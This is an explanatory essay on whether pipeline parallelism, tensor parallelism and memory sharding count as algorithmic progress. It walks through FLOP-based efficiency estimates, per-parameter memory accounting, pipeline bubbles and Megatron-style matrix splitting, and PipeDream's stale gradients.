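# Do Memory-Sharding and Model-Parallelism Advances Count as Algorithmic Progress?

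## How training progress is counted in FLOP, and what the count leaves out

Model parallelism and memory sharding are ways of training a neural network too large for one chip. Model parallelism divides the network's arithmetic among many chips, and sharding divides the data those chips store during training. Engineers usually combine the two with activation checkpointing and mixed-precision training, which cut the memory each chip needs. Together these methods made it practical to train language models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers a network learns).

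It is less clear what kind of progress memory sharding and model parallelism represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three drivers of frontier AI: compute, algorithmic advances and data. It calls one model more efficient than another if it takes less compute to reach the same performance. A method that lets a thousand chips share one model does not obviously meet that definition, because the chips still perform about as much arithmetic together as a single chip would if one could be built large enough to hold the model. But the method is a way to carry out a computation, which is roughly what most people mean by an algorithm. The choice of unit matters here because the best-known estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress all rely on counts of arithmetic operations.

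### Compute, loss and the trade between them

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.

Researchers estimate a language model's training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the 6 by adding 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass, which turns text into predictions, and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The 2 FLOP in the forward pass are one multiplication and one addition. The formula leaves out a further term for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one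 another, which grows with the length of the text.

The usual yardstick of performance is loss, the model's average prediction error on text, where lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters and tokens. The standard form, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data grew. A/N^α is the error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the error from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from many training runs. Neither this formula nor C ≈ 6ND includes the number of chips, their memory, the links between them or the length of the run in days.

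Researchers can compare two training methods by the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's training compute must grow to match the new method's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined this measure for improvements that developers add after training, such as better prompting, but others have since applied it to training itself. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some reference method.

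Training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens takes 6 × 7.5 billion × 150 billion, or 6.75 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a better optimizer (the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the parameters) reaches the same loss with half the FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. If a laboratory adopts the new optimizer and still uses 6.75 × 10²¹ FLOP, its effective compute is 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, because the old optimizer would have needed that much to produce an equally good model.

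The example assumes that the gain is 2 at every scale. Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, points out that people often conflate the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones with the compute that new methods save in matching old ones. If the gain is constant, the two are the same number. If the gain grows with scale, as some evidence suggests, they differ, and a single figure for "algorithmic progress" is meaningful only with the amount of compute at which it applies.

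### Three estimates

In the first well-known measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how many FLOP later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code, stopped each when it reached that accuracy, and multiplied its FLOP per image by the number of images it had processed. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Most of the reduction came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass also took half as many FLOP.

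They counted FLOP because their own research was usually "FLOPS bound rather than memory or communication bound", meaning that it was limited by the speed of arithmetic. They acknowledged that the count left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic, keeping chips busier, and better low-level code, and they listed these among the reasons why 44× might be too low. A comparison in the same paper gives some idea of how much the count omits. The FLOP needed to reach a harder ImageNet target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, had fallen about tenfold, while entrants in a public competition had cut the dollar cost of reaching it by a factor of 184. The two figures cover different periods, and the second also reflects cheaper hardware and cloud services, so systems engineering, which the FLOP count leaves out, explains only part of the gap.

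Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied the same question for text, using statistics instead of retraining. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on two old benchmarks, one drawn from Wikipedia and the other the Penn Treebank. They then fitted the scaling law above, but multiplied N and D each by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date, so that a parameter in a 2022 model counts for more than one in a 2014 model. These factors capture the improvement in loss that the raw numbers of parameters and tokens don't explain, which the paper treats as algorithmic progress. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. On their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

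A rate of that order, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that they had not observed a gain nearly that large between actual models. The number became a standard reference anyway, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the study for an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 3× a year now looks less precise than it did. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that their fit treats every laboratory in a given year as equally good. If laboratories with better methods feel less need for huge datasets, runs with a lot of data will tend to use worse methods, and the fit will underestimate the value of data and attribute the difference to the passage of time. The data exponent β is about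 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so on a first pass the rate could be too high by a factor of nine. Whitfill notes that the bias would run the other way if the best laboratories also used the most data, and that the two exponents could differ for reasons unrelated to selection. Anson Ho, reviewing the field for Epoch AI, where he did the original work, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He keeps the central estimate of about 3× a year but, with updated data, now gives it an interval from 1.5× to 64×. He also thinks that much of the measured gain came from better training data rather than from algorithms.

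Newer estimates still disagree. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and got higher rates than the 2024 estimates; Epoch AI's review gives the main result as 6× a year, with a range from 2× to 50×. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) retrained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and got only 1.57× a year.

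In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000× gain. They removed known improvements from a small modern model, first one at a time and then several at once, and measured how much more compute the weakened model needed. All the improvements they tested accounted for less than 10× together. To explain more of the gain, they had to extrapolate to the larger training budgets of 2023. The advantage of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with compute. So does the advantage of a corrected rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. At 2023 budgets, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. In the latest revision, that total is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year from 2012.

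That total should carry a wide margin of error. An earlier version evidently gave 6,930×, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes. The experiments behind the total used models of at most 29 million parameters, but the curves extend to compute budgets several orders of magnitude larger. The revisions haven't changed the method. Each of the three studies holds performance fixed and estimates how many FLOP, or how many parameters and tokens, are needed to reach it.

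### What the fit contains and what the introduction promises

Ho and colleagues describe algorithmic progress more broadly than they measure it. In their introduction, they count changes in "software frameworks" as algorithmic improvements, alongside changes in architectures and optimizers, and they mention FlashAttention as an example of a specific innovation. FlashAttention computes exactly the same attention result as older code but moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory, which saves time but almost no FLOP.

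The fit, however, uses only four facts about each model: its test score, its date, its number of parameters and the size of its training set. If two laboratories train the same model on the same text in the same month, their rows in the dataset are identical, even if one finishes in three weeks with FlashAttention and an excellent software framework while the other has neither and takes ten. The estimated rate of progress is the same whichever laboratory's model is included. If the faster laboratory uses the seven weeks it saved to train a larger model, the higher parameter count does enter the data, but it is counted as growth in physical compute.

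The 8.4-month estimate can still be right for FLOP efficiency, but because the definition and the measure don't match, it is not the pace of everything the introduction lists. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, so a cleaner scrape of the web raises measured "algorithmic" progress, while a better way of running the same computation on a thousand chips does not. Official usage does not settle the boundary either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts software and infrastructure under compute, so a software framework would not count as algorithmic progress at all.

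Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7×, but add that this may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. The same could be true of any method that lets a laboratory use compute it could not have used before, and their fit would attribute that benefit to compute.

Gundlach and colleagues write that a focus on training FLOP efficiency "necessarily omits many critical innovations". They name FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. They also name two forms of model parallelism that they say make large-scale training more feasible: pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers of the network, and tensor parallelism, in which chips split the matrices inside each layer. They conclude that FLOP efficiency is one of several dimensions of progress,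 and they do not try to quantify the others.

### What fills a chip's memory

Such methods were needed because of how much data a chip must hold in memory during a training step. The chip first runs a batch of text forward through the network and keeps the intermediate results, called activations. It then works backward through the layers, using the activations to compute a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and amount by which a small change in the parameter would change the loss. Finally, the optimizer updates the parameters. When memory use is highest, the chip holds the parameters (also called weights), the gradients, the optimizer's records and the activations.

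Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, bases each update on past gradients as well as the latest one. For each parameter, it stores a running average of the gradients (the momentum) and a running measure of how much they vary (the variance). In mixed-precision training, the chip does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), but the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each) because its updates need the accuracy. It therefore also keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight. The momentum, the variance and this copy of the weights make up the optimizer state. The table applies the memory accounting from *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), to a model of 7.5 billion parameters.

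| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 7.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 15 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 15 GB |
| Optimizer state: copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 30 GB |
| Optimizer state: momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 30 GB |
| Optimizer state: variance, 32-bit | 4 | 30 GB |
| Total | 16 | 120 GB |

The total is therefore 2 + 2 + 12 = 16 bytes per parameter, and the weights the finished model uses account for an eighth of it. Rajbhandari and colleagues used large graphics processors (GPUs) with 32 GB of memory. Chips now have more, but models have also grown. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters need 16 terabytes.

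Activations take additional memory, which grows with the number of layers, their width, the length of the text and the number of texts in the batch, rather than in simple proportion to the parameter count. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues count 3 GB for the 16-bit weights and 24 GB for everything in the table. Activations add about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, and temporary buffers can add several gigabytes more. Gaps between stored blocks also waste memory, and in extreme cases Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

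The studies of algorithmic progress could easily miss the value of getting around a chip's memory limit. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained would have needed less than half a gigabyte, and a chip's memory is not a constraint at that size.

### More chips, and how busy they are

The oldest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, so all copies make the same update and stay identical. With 64 chips, a laboratory can process a batch in close to a sixty-fourth of the time. But data parallelism doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs. Each one still has to hold the full 120 GB from the example, so the cluster stores 64 identical copies, or 7,680 GB in total. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that on 32 GB chips, plain data parallelism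 ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. Buying more chips could not raise that limit, and the largest published models of the time already had around 10 billion parameters.

Once a model has to be split across several chips, the chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. The standard measure of this lost time is model FLOP utilization (MFU), or utilization for short. It is the FLOP/s needed to train the model at its actual speed, as a share of the chips' peak FLOP/s. The 7.5-billion-parameter model from earlier needs 6 × 7.5 billion, or 45 billion, FLOP per token. One Nvidia A100 GPU has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), so it can process at most about 6,930 tokens a second. If it processes 2,770, utilization is 40%.

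The numerator counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, so it excludes calculations that a chip repeats because it had no room to store the results. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the measure tracks progress through the training text and falls when chips wait for data from memory, even though they may look fully occupied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a target utilization of 40% and lists 46% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that ran on 6,144 chips. Many runs score lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady operation on recent Nvidia B300 GPUs, and 18% after allowing for slow restarts.

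The length of a run is the training compute divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilization. In the example, 6.75 × 10²¹ FLOP on 64 A100s takes a little under ten days at 40% utilization and almost twenty at 20%, provided the model fits in memory. The optimizer with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 would cut the ten days to about five. Doubling utilization and switching to the optimizer both halve the length of the run, so they look alike to the person paying for the chips, but only the optimizer changes the number of FLOP and therefore appears in an estimate of algorithmic progress.

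Methods that fit the model into memory are enabling contributions, which make a run feasible that was not feasible before. They differ from efficiency multipliers, such as the optimizer, which reach the same loss with a fixed factor fewer FLOP. Dividing the 120 GB among 64 chips does not change the 6.75 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the run cannot start on 32 GB chips without some such division. Patel and Han draw this distinction in discussing their results. They measured a gain of only 3.7× from six years of better model recipes, against 12× from better data, and suggest that the main value of the work on models lay in "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". This is their interpretation, since their experiment, which stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, could only measure multipliers.

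Whether an enabling contribution counts as "algorithmic progress" depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on how much compute the contribution saved. A laboratory that could not fit 7.5 billion parameters in memory would have trained a smaller model on more tokens and accepted a larger A/N^α, so the contribution is not infinitely valuable merely because the run was impossible without it. Its value depends on how much extra compute the smaller model would have needed to reach the same loss, and on whether it could have reached that loss at all.

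## Splitting one model across many chips: pipeline and tensor parallelism

AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hernandez and Brown took as their baseline, was already too large for one chip. It has 60 million parameters, according to the paper that introduced it, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its designers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs with 3 GB of memory each. Each GPU held half of the feature maps, the grids of numbers that a layer computes from a picture. The designers thought that building a bigger network was mostly a matter of waiting for faster GPUs with more memory.

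Later engineers did not want to wait and wanted a split that would work for more than one architecture. They developed pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips, and tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips.

### Following a batch through GPipe

The simplest way to use eight chips for one model is to put the first eighth of the layers on chip 1, the next eighth on chip 2, and so on. The model then fits, but each chip needs the output of the one before it, so only one chip works at a time and the eight together are no faster than one. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google software library that removes most of this waiting for any network made of a sequence of layers.

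Suppose a network has 32 layers, eight chips hold four layers each, and a batch contains 32 texts. If this is the 7.5-billion-parameter model from earlier, its weights, gradients and optimizer state take 120 GB, or about 15 GB per chip. One training step runs as follows.

1. The library divides the batch into equal micro-batches, for example eight micro-batches of four texts.
2. Chip 1 runs the first micro-batch through layers 1 to 4, sends the result to chip 2 and starts on the second micro-batch. Chip 2 runs the first micro-batch through layers 5 to 8 and sends it on to chip 3. After a while all eight chips are busy, each with a different micro-batch.
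3. To save memory, the chips keep only the activations at the boundaries between them and discard the rest.
4. When every micro-batch has gone forward, chip 8 starts the backward pass. It recomputes the activations it discarded, works out the gradients for layers 29 to 32, and sends chip 7 the gradient for the activations that chip 7 had supplied. Chip 7 does the same for its own layers, and so on back to chip 1.
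5. Each chip adds up its gradients from all eight micro-batches. Only then does it update its weights, once for the whole batch.

Chip 8 has nothing to do while the first micro-batch is on its way to it, and chip 1 has nothing to do while the first gradients are on their way back. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble, and its size follows from a simple count. Let p be the number of stages (here, chips) and m the number of micro-batches, and call the time that one stage needs for one micro-batch a slot. The last stage receives its first micro-batch after p − 1 slots and then needs m slots to process them all, so the forward pass takes m + p − 1 slots. Every stage works for m of those slots and waits for the other p − 1. The slots of the backward pass are longer, but the same count applies in reverse. The idle share of the total time is therefore

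(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and eight micro-batches, the chips are idle 7/15 of the time, or 47%. If the library cuts the same 32 texts into 32 micro-batches of one text each, the idle share drops to 7/39, or 18%. With a single micro-batch it is 7/8, the same as in the simple arrangement where one chip works at a time. The formula assumes that all stages take equally long and that sending data between chips takes no time.

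Huang and colleagues call the idle time "almost negligible" once there are at least four micro-batches per stage, which seems a little generous. In their test with a transformer on eight chips and 32 micro-batches, training ran 6.3 times as fast as in a baseline where only one chip works at a time, while the formula predicts 6.6. With only four micro-batches in total, training ran 4.8 times as fast as the baseline, compared with a predicted 2.9. One likely reason is that chips can recompute activations while they wait. The team also adjusted the batch size where memory required it, so the runs are not perfectly comparable.

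The gains in model size are much larger. On chips with 16 GB of memory, the biggest transformer that Huang and colleagues could fit on one chip without GPipe had 282 million parameters. Discarding and recomputing activations raised the single-chip limit to 786 million. With 128 partitions, the limit was 83.9 billion, almost 300 times the starting point. For AmoebaNet, an image-recognition network, the limit on chips with 8 GB rose from 82 million parameters on one chip to 1.8 billion on eight. The increase was not proportional to the number of chips because AmoebaNet's parameters are spread unevenly over its layers.

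These figures describe what would fit in memory, and the models the team trained for its results were smaller. An AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters, split over four chips, reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet. A translation model with 6 billion parameters, split over 16 chips, learned to translate 102 languages into English and outperformed separate 350-million-parameter models on 100 language pairs.

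GPipe also works with slow connections, because the chips exchange data only at the boundaries between stages. On GPUs without fast links, a transformer split into eight partitions trained 3.3 times as fast as one split into two, compared with an ideal speedup of four times.

### Schedules that shorten the wait

Cutting the batch into as many micro-batches as possible, as the formula suggests, has two drawbacks. First, a chip handles very small pieces of work inefficiently. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) found that larger micro-batches raised the throughput of a single GPU by up to 1.3 times. Second, GPipe's schedule completes all the forward passes before the first backward pass, so each chip has to keep some activations for every micro-batch. With a large m, these activations take up the memory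 that the pipeline was supposed to save.

A schedule called one-forward-one-backward, or 1F1B, fixes the memory problem. *PipeDream* (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as part of a system that updates weights without waiting for the whole batch. Narayanan and colleagues use a version that does wait. After a short warm-up, each chip alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for an earlier one, whose activations it can then free. A chip therefore holds activations for at most p micro-batches instead of m, which is eight instead of 32 in the example with eight stages and 32 micro-batches. The idle time is the same as in GPipe, but the lower memory use lets a team use a larger m.

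Narayanan and colleagues then reduced the idle time by interleaving the stages. In an ordinary pipeline of 16 layers on four chips, chip 1 holds layers 1 to 4. In an interleaved pipeline, chip 1 holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, chip 2 holds layers 3, 4, 11 and 12, and each micro-batch goes round the chips twice. Because each piece of work is half as long, the chips at the far end wait half as long for their first piece. With v pieces per chip, the idle time shrinks by a factor of v and the data sent between chips grows by the same factor. The interleaved schedule improved throughput by 10% or more in some of their tests, but the advantage narrowed with larger batches, where there was less idle time to remove and more data to send.

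*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) eliminated nearly all of the remaining idle time, which had looked unavoidable for several years, by splitting the backward pass into two calculations. One gives the gradient for a layer's input, which the previous stage needs before it can start its own backward pass. The other gives the gradient for the layer's weights, which isn't needed until the optimizer runs at the end of the batch. Standard software performs the two together, so the previous stage waits for both. If the chip computes and sends the input gradient first, it can compute the weight gradients later, when it would otherwise be idle.

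The stages still had to wait before each update. The chips normally combine their results to compute the size of the whole model's gradient, so that they can scale down an unusually large one, and to check for invalid numbers. Every stage has to stop for these checks, which rarely change anything. Qi and colleagues therefore let each stage update using partial information, then undo and repeat the update if the full check finds a problem.

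The table uses formulas from Narayanan et al. and Qi et al. for eight stages and 32 micro-batches, assuming that the forward pass and each half of the backward pass take equally long. The last column gives peak activation memory as a multiple of what one micro-batch needs on one chip.

| Schedule | Idle share of total time | Activations held at peak |
|---|---|---|
| GPipe, without recomputation | 18% | 32 |
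| 1F1B | 18% | 8 |
| Interleaved, two pieces per chip | 10% | more than 8 |
| Zero-bubble, memory-saving version | 7% | 8 |
| Zero-bubble, full version | 0% | 15 |

Real pipelines come fairly close to these figures. For a model with 28.3 billion parameters on 32 A100 GPUs, with 96 micro-batches, Qi and colleagues calculated from measured running times that 1F1B leaves the chips idle 26% of the time, compared with 24% from the simple formula. Their best schedule cut idle time to 0.4% and raised measured throughput by 30%, from 0.76 to 0.99 texts per second per GPU, but it also raised memory use per GPU from 43 to 74 GB. With memory limited to about what 1F1B uses, throughput improved by at most 23% across their tests. They later found that a V-shaped arrangement, in which the first chip holds both the first and the last layers, removes most of the idle time without the extra memory.

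### Dividing the matrices inside a layer

A pipeline can't have more stages than the model has layers, and GPipe assumes that each layer fits on one chip. Tensor parallelism has neither limit. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) at Nvidia worked out a simple form of it for transformers that needs only a few extra lines in an existing program.

About two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer layer belong to its feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input X by a weight matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second weight matrix B:

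Y = GeLU(XA), Z = YB

GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. If two chips share the block, one option is to split A by rows, so that chip 1 computes X₁A₁ and chip 2 computes X₂A₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the matching halves of the input. The product XA is the sum of the two results. The chips have to exchange and add them before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. For instance, GeLU(1) is about 0.84 and GeLU(−1) is about −0.16, which add up to 0.68, but GeLU(1 − 1) is 0.

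Shoeybi and colleagues avoid this exchange by splitting A by columns. Each chip has the whole of X and half of A's columns, so it computes half of the columns of XA completely. It can apply GeLU to them on its own:

Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁), Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂)

Chip 1 now holds the left half of Y and chip 2 the right half. If they split the second matrix B by rows, chip 1 needs only the top half of B to use Y₁, and chip 2 only the bottom half to use Y₂. The block's output is

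Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

and the chips need to communicate only for this last addition. They do so with an operation called an all-reduce, in which every chip contributes a matrix and every chip receives the sum. In the backward pass, each chip's half of A contributes to the gradient for X, so the chips need one more all-reduce to add these contributions.

The attention block, the other main part of the layer, is even easier to divide because it already consists of separate units called heads, and each chip computes some of them. It also needs one all-reduce in each direction, which makes four per layer. The chips duplicate some small calculations, such as layer normalization (a rescaling of the activations), because repeating them takes less time than sending the results between chips. This adds slightly to the FLOP the hardware performs.

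In the 7.5-billion-parameter model that Narayanan and colleagues tested, A has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. They split A across four GPUs, so each GPU held a 4,096-by-4,096 block.

### Why tensor parallelism stays inside a server

Four all-reduces per layer create a lot of traffic. In the trillion-parameter model that Narayanan and colleagues tested, the activations of a 2,048-token text at any one layer are about 52 million numbers, or 105 MB in 16-bit format. By their formula, if eight chips share each layer, each chip has to communicate seven times that amount, about 730 MB, per layer for each text. Adjacent pipeline stages send only 105 MB in each direction, regardless of how many layers they contain. The chips sharing a layer must also wait for each all-reduce to finish before they start the layer's next step.

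This is manageable among the chips of one server, which are connected by very fast links. In the 2019 experiments, the bandwidth was 300 GB per second between GPUs in the same server but 100 GB per second between servers, and each server's 16 GPUs had to share the slower connection. Spreading a layer too widely also shrinks each chip's share of the matrices, and GPUs multiply small matrices less efficiently. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server, and pipeline parallelism beyond that.

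The largest model in the 2019 paper had 8.3 billion parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues trained it on 512 V100 GPUs, with eight GPUs sharing each copy of the model and 64 copies working in data parallel. Together the GPUs sustained 15.1 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). The baseline, a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, sustained 0.039 petaFLOP/s. At that speed, 512 GPUs would have reached about 20 petaFLOP/s, so the scaling efficiency was 76%. (The body of the paper gives 74%, but 76% fits the throughput figure.) The baseline used 30% of the GPU's peak speed, so the large run used about 23%.

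### Combining the methods at a trillion parameters

Eight-way tensor parallelism would not have let Nvidia train much larger models. Shoeybi and colleagues expected that a model of more than 16 billion parameters would need more memory than 16 of their GPUs had, and suggested combining tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism is also limited, because each chip needs at least one text from the batch. Narayanan and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, with a batch of 1,536 texts. Data parallelism alone could have used at most 1,536 GPUs, even if each could have held the model, and the run used roughly 10,000.

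Narayanan and colleagues combined all three methods. To train their largest model, which had 1,008 billion parameters, they split each layer across eight GPUs in a server, linked 64 such groups into a pipeline, and ran six copies of the pipeline in data parallel, using 8 × 64 × 6 = 3,072 A100 GPUs. Each batch had 3,072 texts, or 512 per pipeline. If a micro-batch is one text, each GPU is idle for 63/575, or 11%, of the time without interleaving.

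The system reached 502 petaFLOP/s, or 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is 52% of the peak. A quarter of that arithmetic went to recomputing activations, so model FLOP utilization, which excludes recomputation, was about 39%. The team ran only enough training steps to measure the speed, and from it estimated that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training software, had already combined the same three methods for models of up to a trillion parameters. At the 37.6 petaFLOP/s that Narayanan and colleagues cite for comparison, training a model of this size would have taken about 40 months. Much of the difference comes from more and faster GPUs, but DeepSpeed had reached only 36% of its hardware's peak, so some comes from better schedules and low-level code.

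A poor combination of the methods could halve the speed, even on a cluster with fast links throughout. The team tried different divisions between tensor and pipeline parallelism for a 162-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, and throughput was highest when each tensor group filled exactly one server. They chose the settings by rules of thumb instead of an automatic search, so the hardware may be capable of more than 52%.

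Narayanan and colleagues also reduced the data sent between servers when the two methods are combined. After an all-reduce, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same activations, and a naive program would send eight identical copies to the next server. They instead had each GPU send a different eighth, and the receiving server reassembled the whole over its fast internal links. This raised throughput by up to 11%.

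### Why the loss stays the same

None of these changes should affect what the model learns from a batch. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its texts, and grouping the texts differently does not change that average. A pipeline computes the terms in groups, on different chips and in a different order. Tensor parallelism splits the long sums inside each matrix product and adds the parts afterwards. The update is the same as a single enormous chip would make, as long as each micro-batch goes forward and backward through the same weights and the chips finish the whole batch before they update.

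The only difference is rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. But when Qi and colleagues changed only the schedule and kept the same random seed, the loss after every step was identical to the last bit under 1F1B and their own schedules.

Networks that use batch normalization, which is common in image recognition, are an exception. Batch normalization rescales activations using their average over the batch. GPipe computes that average over each micro-batch, so the number of micro-batches affects the result. GPT-style language models don't have this problem because they use layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations separately.

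A pipeline can also affect the loss indirectly, by giving a team a reason to use larger batches. More texts per batch allow more micro-batches, which reduces idle time. But Shoeybi and colleagues warn that very large batches can lower accuracy or slow convergence, so a team that enlarges its batch for this reason may get a worse loss per FLOP. The larger batch would have the same effect on a single chip, so it seems wrong to attribute that effect to the pipeline, but in practice the decision to use a pipeline and the choice of batch size are hard to separate.

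### PipeDream and the price of not waiting

PipeDream, the system that 1F1B comes from, does change the gradients. Harlap and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University built it to eliminate the idle time by feeding new batches into the pipeline continuously, without stopping for updates. Each stage updates its weights whenever it finishes a backward pass.

The difficulty is that the weights move on while a batch is in the pipeline. With four stages, the first stage runs batch 5 forward after it has applied the update from batch 1. By the time batch 5 comes back, the stage has also applied the updates from batches 2, 3 and 4. A gradient that mixes the two sets of weights isn't the gradient of the loss at any setting of the weights, and Harlap and colleagues found that training this way failed to reach normal accuracy. Their solution, weight stashing, is to keep the old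 weights until the batch returns and use them for the backward pass. With n stages and learning rate ν, the update becomes

w⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = w⁽ᵗ⁾ − ν · ∇f(w₁⁽ᵗ⁻ⁿ⁺¹⁾, w₂⁽ᵗ⁻ⁿ⁺²⁾, …, wₙ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here f is the loss, ∇f its gradient, and wᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ the weights of stage i after t batches. An ordinary update would have t in every superscript. In PipeDream, the last stage uses current weights, but the first stage computes its gradient with weights that are n − 1 updates old, then applies that gradient to its newest weights. The stashed copies also take up memory, which large models are short of, as Huang and colleagues objected.

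Harlap and colleagues treat training time as the product of statistical efficiency, the number of passes through the data needed to reach a target accuracy, and hardware efficiency, the time per pass. PipeDream makes statistical efficiency less certain but greatly improves hardware efficiency. Compared with data parallelism on slow networks, it reached the target accuracy 5.1 times as fast for VGG16, an image-recognition model with many parameters to synchronize, and 1.45 times as fast for the smaller Inception-v3. These models are small by current standards, none larger than 550 MB.

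Stale gradients are a bigger problem for large language models. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) notes that the delay grows with the number of stages, which can reach tens or hundreds. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which asynchronous training with 16 stages ended with a validation loss more than 0.2 higher than that of synchronous training. A synchronous run could have reached the asynchronous run's loss with fewer FLOP.

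The penalty may be avoidable. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) notes that PipeDream does not correct for the delay, and adapts Nesterov momentum to do so. *One-Step Gradient Delay* limits the delay to a single update and adds a correction called error feedback. In a run with a 10-billion-parameter model and 200 billion tokens, this eliminated the gap in training loss with the synchronous baseline. However, that result comes from one model size, and delayed gradients hurt some optimizers much more than others. *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) analyses how much PipeDream's stale weights slow down learning, and describes itself as the first theory of the method.

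### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*One-Step Gradient Delay* acknowledges that asynchronous pipelines remain much less explored than synchronous ones for training language models. The more established line of work extends the 2021 combination to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Two examples are *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which uses Nvidia's successor to the Megatron-LM software, and *Piper* (2026), which models the resources that pipelining and other kinds of parallelism need and combines them accordingly. Both draw on GPipe, PipeDream and the zero-bubble schedules.

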